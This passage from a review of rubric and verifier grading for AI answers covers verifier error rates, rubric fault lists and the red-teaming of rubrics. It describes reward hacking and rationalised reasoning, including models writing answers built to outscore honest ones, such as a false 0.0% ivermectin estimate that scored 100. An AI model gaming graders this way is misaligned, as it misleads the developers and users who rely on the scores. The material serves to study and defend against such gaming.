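| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Most verifiers accept too many invalid steps. One reason is that most steps in the training data are correct (73.1% in one widely used set), so a verifier can do well in training by accepting nearly every step. GenPRM-7B catches the most invalid steps, but it also rejects almost half of the valid ones.

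If GPT-4o's mistakes were independent across steps, it would accept every step of a flawless five-step solution only 39% of the time (0.829⁵). It would accept every step of a solution with one invalid step about 20% of the time.

Accepting unsound work does more lasting harm than rejecting sound work when a developer uses the verdicts to choose among many attempts. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's solutions are sound, and the grader accepts all of these plus a share $\alpha$ of the unsound ones. However many attempts the model makes, the chance that an accepted solution is sound is

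$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If a fifth of the solutions are sound and the grader accepts all of those plus 40% of the unsound ones, 38% of the solutions it accepts are sound. If it accepts only 10% of the unsound ones, that share rises to 71%. A grader that rejects some sound solutions but accepts no unsound ones only makes the developer wait longer for a sound solution.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a verifier to prefer a correct step to an incorrect one at the same point in a solution, which reduced the share of invalid steps it accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. Some of the incorrect examples were later steps from the same solution, such as the final root of a quadratic equation placed before the simplification that leads to it. Such a step may be true, but it doesn't yet follow from the steps before it.

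The best judges of 2026 are probably more accurate than the verifiers in the table, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others are small. The evidence for them is less direct, though. In Xu and colleagues' validation, the average score from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro differed from the human score by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics, on a scale from 0 to 1. But close agreement on scores doesn't show that a judge finds the first invalid step, because two graders can both give a five-step solution 0.8 and reject different steps.

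A model grader and a human expert sometimes differ on how much an answer must explain. In one thermodynamics problem, GPT-5.2 gave half credit to a correct entropy formula because the answer did not explain the process behind it. A human expert gave full credit because the formula already implied the process.

In mathematics, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) can determine whether each step follows. Zheng and colleagues note that this method is hard to extend to reasoning in ordinary language, especially when some constraints are implicit.

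### Reasoning written to fit the answer

Even a grader that judged every step correctly would be assessing only the text. A model can recall an answer and then write a valid derivation that leads to it. Some training data encourages this. In one of their methods, Yu and colleagues gave a language model a question and a list of key steps, and had it turn them into a fluent account of someone thinking the problem through. Other models then trained on 80,000 of these accounts.

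For a mathematical proof, it hardly matters whether the model reached its answer through the reasoning it gives, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. It matters more when a developer wants to know how the model will handle new cases. A model might recognize carbon monoxide poisoning from the word "boiler" and then give the symptoms as its reason. Its explanation would deserve full marks, but the model might miss the same poisoning when the case describes a family with a faulty gas fire instead.

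### Medicine and law

Mang and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, and Xie and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics and programming. In medicine and law, few steps follow with certainty. The fact that the family's symptoms ease when they leave the house supports carbon monoxide poisoning but doesn't prove it. A grader has to judge whether that fact favors this diagnosis over the others and whether the answer deals with the evidence against it, such as the normal oxygen readings. Two doctors may weigh that evidence differently, and two lawyers may disagree about how much weight to give a precedent.

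Results from physics suggest that reasoning is harder to grade than numerical answers. In PhysElite, the judges' scores differed from the human scores by 0.07 for numerical answers and 0.12 for qualitative conclusions, even though those conclusions follow from physical laws.

An expert can make the reasoning easier to check by writing the decisive inference into the rubric, as in the last criterion for the family with the boiler. The judge can still miss a bad argument elsewhere in the answer, such as a wrong reason for sending the daughter home early.

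## How can a rubric be tested for this fault before it is used?

An expert can include the key inference in a rubric and still overlook an easy way to score well without it. A benchmark author can look for such gaps in advance by inspecting the criteria, regrading the same answers under a changed rubric, or having a model write bad answers designed to score well.

### Inspecting the criteria

Aich and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snorkel AI, sort rubric faults into nine kinds in a list called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy). The examples below apply it to the family with the boiler.

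| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The advice is appropriate" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Interprets the oxygen readings correctly", without the correct interpretation |
| Non-atomic | "Is accurate, complete and polite" as a single criterion |
| Missing criteria | Nothing on whether the family can go home |
| Rigid | Requires the exact phrase "carboxyhemoglobin level" |
| Redundant | One point for mentioning carbon monoxide and another for naming the gas |
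| Hackable | A point for each possible cause, with no limit |
| Misaligned | A point for explaining how to service a boiler |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for headings and one for the diagnosis |

People can apply a list of rubric faults fairly consistently. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues) reports that pairs of human annotators using an earlier version of its list, which had eight faults, agreed 87% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

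Aich and colleagues also calculate 17 numerical signals from a rubric's content. One is based on the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and if $n_e$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Suppose five doctors vote on three criteria from the boiler rubric:

| Criterion | Votes for "essential" | Ratio |
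|---|---|---|
| Concludes that carbon monoxide is the likeliest cause and that the readings do not rule it out | 5 | 1.0 |
| Recommends a check of the boiler | 4 | 0.6 |
| Notes that nobody has a fever | 1 | −0.6 |

For each task, Aich and colleagues have GPT-5.5 invent a panel of five experts with different roles, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of ambulance records. A criterion counts as core if its ratio is above zero, which takes three of the five votes. If the experts voted at random, about half of all criteria would pass. Lawshe suggested a minimum of 0.99 for five or six raters, according to *Developing and validating a HEalthCare NAvigation Competency (HECNAC) Scale for refugees*, so all five would have to agree. Even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence when one model plays all five experts, because they may share its mistakes.

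### Rubrics damaged on purpose

To test whether the signals reveal particular faults, the researchers made 720 damaged versions of 60 rubrics written by human experts. Each version had one of eight faults in roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of its criteria. For the hackable versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original requirements with checks on features such as keywords, headings and length.

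A simple classifier then tried to identify the fault from the changes in the 17 signals. On the 480 versions with half the criteria damaged, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

The comparison gives the classifier an advantage because it used each rubric's undamaged original as a baseline. Claude did not see the originals, and someone writing a new rubric won't have one either. Claude also had to recognize undamaged rubrics, and it called only 18% of them healthy.

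A low average content validity ratio seems to be a useful sign of this fault, even without the original rubric for comparison. Hackable criteria lowered this average more than any other fault did, and a randomly chosen hackable version had a higher average than a randomly chosen original only 13% of the time. An author with many rubrics could therefore check those with unusually low averages first. But half of the criteria in the hackable versions were hackable, and a rubric with only two or three such criteria would be harder to spot.

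The ratio can also miss criteria that only check whether an answer mentions something. A doctor might reasonably call "mentions carbon monoxide" essential, even though the answer that sends the family home also meets that criterion. Yudkowsky and colleagues' raters had the same difficulty with thoroughness items on medical checklists.

Other signals are easy to inflate. Merging several criteria into one made the rubrics look more relevant on average, because a compound criterion touches more of the task. Training a model to write rubrics with high average relevance would probably produce long, compound criteria.

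Most of the 17 signals don't take weights into account, so the researchers check the weights separately. They rank the criteria by weight and by content validity ratio, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 expert rubrics they could score this way, which means those rubrics tended to give more weight to criteria that the panel of simulated experts considered less essential. The average correlation was only 0.195. Some of the ten may be false alarms, since a short rubric can have a slightly negative correlation by chance, and the human experts may have judged the criteria better than the simulated ones. But a negative correlation is a good reason to ask the human experts about their weights.

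A single model's opinion on whether a rubric is hackable is weak evidence, even if the model grades answers reliably. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, asked five model judges to look for faults in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, using the version of RIFT with eight faults. One judge called 1.6% of the rubrics hackable, and another called 41.9% of them hackable. For each fault, the judges agreed poorly on where it occurred (average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30), but the same models agreed well on whether an answer met a criterion (0.74 to 0.88).

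### Splitting criteria and regrading

Dixit and Hosseini also tested how much one fault, bundling, changes the scores. They looked for criteria that ask for "at least one of" or "all of" several things, and split each into separate criteria that shared its points equally. The same judge then graded the same answers again.

Suppose a criterion worth 6 points lists three actions: giving oxygen, measuring carbon monoxide in the blood and keeping the family out of the house. An answer recommends only oxygen.

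| Wording of the bundle | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | 6 | 2 |
| All of the three | 0 | 2 |

Splitting should therefore lower scores on "at least one of" criteria and raise them on "all of" criteria. A judge that had just become stricter would lower both. The directions reverse for penalties. For example, if the penalty for giving at least one of three dangerous pieces of advice is 6 points, an answer that gives one of them loses 6 points before the split and only 2 after.

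Splitting the bundles changed scores on HealthBench Professional as expected. It lowered the average score by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100 in conversations with an "at least one of" bundle, depending on the answering model and the judge. It raised the average by 18.9 points in conversations with an "all of" bundle. The effects were smaller across the whole benchmark because many conversations had no bundles.

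Splitting every bundle lowered the overall scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points but left their ranking unchanged under two judges. When the researchers added a seventh model and used fewer conversations, two models that were 0.3 points apart swapped places under one judge. Bundling therefore matters little for ranking models whose scores are well apart, but it could affect whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

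The effect also depends on the benchmark. Splitting changed scores by less than a point on LiveMedBench, another medical test. It mostly raised scores on MentalHealthBench, because 53% of the "at least one of" bundles in that benchmark are penalties.

### When to split a bundle

Dixit and Hosseini advise splitting bundled requirements into separate criteria and dividing the points among them. This also guards against judges that mark a compound criterion as met when only part of it is.

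The training experiments point the other way, since *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that requiring the same criteria to be met together recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The two results are compatible because Dixit and Hosseini regraded finished answers and measured how much the scores changed, not whether the better answers gained. They acknowledge that an author may have bundled the requirements deliberately, and that clinicians would have to judge which scoring is better.

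Whether to split a criterion should depend on what each part is worth alone. Giving oxygen and keeping the family out of the house each help, so an author can split them. "Carbon monoxide is likely" and "the normal readings do not rule it out" belong together, because a doctor who hears only the first may dismiss it after looking at the oximeter. Alternatives also belong together. If either of two drugs would be suitable and the author splits "recommends at least one of them", an answer that lists both drugs would get twice the credit of one that chooses, which encourages criterion stuffing.

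### Comparing answers of different quality

A rubric should give the better of two answers the higher score, and its author can check this by scoring answers of known quality. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, requires each rubric to separate an expert's work from deliberately degraded versions.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to each criterion. The researchers collect five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, then compare how often each model's answers meet the criterion. If all eight answers mention carbon monoxide, the gap for that criterion is zero. If four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker ones reach the right conclusion, the gap is 80% − 33%, or 47 points. They remove a criterion if the weaker model leads by more than 10 points, or if another model decides that an evasive or weak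 answer could meet it.

A stronger model can outscore a weaker one because it writes longer answers, which meet more of the criteria that only check whether something is present. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a criterion measures correctness. The most informative bad answer to test keeps the length, vocabulary and layout of a good one and changes only the conclusion.

Tied scores can reveal missing criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet task where every attempt puts the right totals in a new column. One attempt uses a formula that updates when the data change, while another pastes in fixed numbers. Both get the same score because no criterion distinguishes them. Someone who understands the task still has to decide whether the difference matters.

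### Attacking the rubric

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, test rubrics by having a model try to earn a high score with an unsupported answer. Their benchmark has 169 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain what is missing or contradictory. Each question comes with a certificate, a list of claims that an answer may and may not make. The test has four steps:

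1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. A verifier, also Claude Opus 5, checks whether the attacking answer breaks the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

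One question asks for a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gives 15 points for a percentage with one decimal place, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for stating 0.0% for prevention because no trials exist. The attacking answer gives 0.0% and scores 100, while the honest answer, which explains that the documents support no estimate, scores 36.

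This rubric rewards form by giving points for a decimal place and a confident tone. Its 0.0% criterion also requires a false claim, since a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. Making the criteria more specific would not have helped, because the model that wrote them had misinterpreted the evidence.

The attack succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. It succeeded on 36% to 98% of 45 harder questions, which the researchers chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them. A crude rubric that only required a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of these harder questions, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that a detailed rubric can show an attacker exactly which false claim to make.

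Rubrics written directly from the certificates did not fail on any of the 45. This suggests that a rubric can reward honest answers to these questions if its writer knows what the evidence supports. But the verifier used the same certificates, so a mistake in a certificate would affect both the rubric and the check.

Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the attack's success rate on the 45 questions from 36% to 22% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for those by Claude Sonnet 5. Results also varied among rubrics by the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 questions, and on 27 questions the attack succeeded against some of the six and failed against others. An author should therefore attack the rubric they intend to publish rather than rely on the record of the model that wrote it.

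A rubric that fails under attack may still work in ordinary use. In a small test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 questions, and a generated rubric was used to pick the best. On all 13 questions with at least one honest answer, the chosen answer was honest. The test did not cover reinforcement learning, which searches much harder for high scores than a choice among five answers does.

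### How much depends on the verifier

The measured success rate also depends heavily on who decides that an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the verifier:

| Verifier | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.6% |

The other two verifiers flagged all 15 answers that Claude Opus flagged, as well as some that it didn't. Claude may have missed violations in those additional answers, or the others may have applied the certificates too strictly. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers. The researchers found that these three did omit or misattribute something the certificate required.

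No person has settled the disputed cases. In an earlier check of 40 other answers, one of the benchmark's authors agreed with the Claude verifier on 38. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the author names the verifier, and comparisons between rubrics need to use the same verifier throughout.

### Repairing what an attack finds

In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attacks to improve a rubric for ordinary questions. A model writes an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without a revision.

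In one example, a rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The repair adds a check for this error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. The better answer scored higher in 70.1% of pairs with rubrics written in a single attempt, and in 77.1% after the attacks and repairs. The figure was only 71.7% when the model looked for loopholes without writing out bad answers, so writing them in full seems worth the effort.

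Each repair covers only the defect the attack exposed. A criterion about the continent, for example, would not catch a wrong population figure. The criteria in *RubricArmor* also have equal weight, so each new one reduces the conclusion's share of the score. An author who adds criteria after an attack should recalculate failure score retention, the share of the score an answer can keep after failing a core criterion.

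### A procedure for benchmark authors

A rubric writer can first test the rubric on a few prepared answers. Nagl recommends deciding beforehand how each one should score. A blank page, an off-topic answer and a copy of the question's facts should score near zero, and a reference solution should score high. The writer then edits real answers one at a time. Adding padding or an invented authority should not raise an answer's score, paraphrasing the answer should not change it, and removing the decisive reason should lower it. A different but defensible solution should still earn credit.

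The boiler rubric with ten equal criteria fails this test at once:

| Prepared answer | Expected result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the doctor's message | Near zero | 0.5 |
| Short correct answer | High | 0.5 |
| Short correct answer padded with facts from the message | No gain | 0.8 |
| Long answer that blames a virus | Low | 0.9 |

Copying the question scores as much as answering it correctly, because five criteria require only facts that the doctor supplied. A better rubric might give 5 points for the conclusion about carbon monoxide and the readings, 3 for giving oxygen and measuring carbon monoxide in the blood, and 2 for keeping the family out of the house. The copy and the long answer would then score 0, and the short answer would score 1.0, with or without padding. But an answer could still get full marks while giving dangerous advice, such as telling a parent to go back and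 watch the boiler. Finding gaps like that requires deliberately trying to write bad answers that score well.

A full check could follow this order:

| Step | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask experts which decision matters most and whether a wrong answer could meet each criterion | Presence criteria, and decisions that no criterion covers | Errors that the experts do not think of |
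| 2. Compare the weights with the experts' priorities and calculate failure score retention | A conclusion that is worth too little | Badly worded or false criteria |
| 3. Score the prepared and edited answers | Credit for copying, padding or a wrong conclusion | Tricks that nobody prepared |
| 4. Split the bundles and regrade | Scores that depend on how the author grouped the requirements | Which grouping is better |
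| 5. Have a strong model attack the rubric several times | Loopholes and errors that the author missed | Loopholes that the attacker missed |
| 6. Have an expert read the highest-scoring attacks and check the judge's verdicts | Whether the rubric or the judge is at fault | Faults in answers that the expert does not read |

In the last step, if the expert agrees that a bad answer meets the criteria, the author has to change the rubric. If the expert disagrees, the author needs a better judge or clearer wording. After any change, the author should repeat steps 2 and 3 and run new attacks, because the repaired rubric will already resist the old ones.

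For a small benchmark, the first three steps may be enough, since the models haven't trained on the rubric. A rubric used as a training reward needs all six. Even then, training may expose loopholes that a few attacks missed, so the developer should keep measuring how much of the newly awarded credit stronger judges reject, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.
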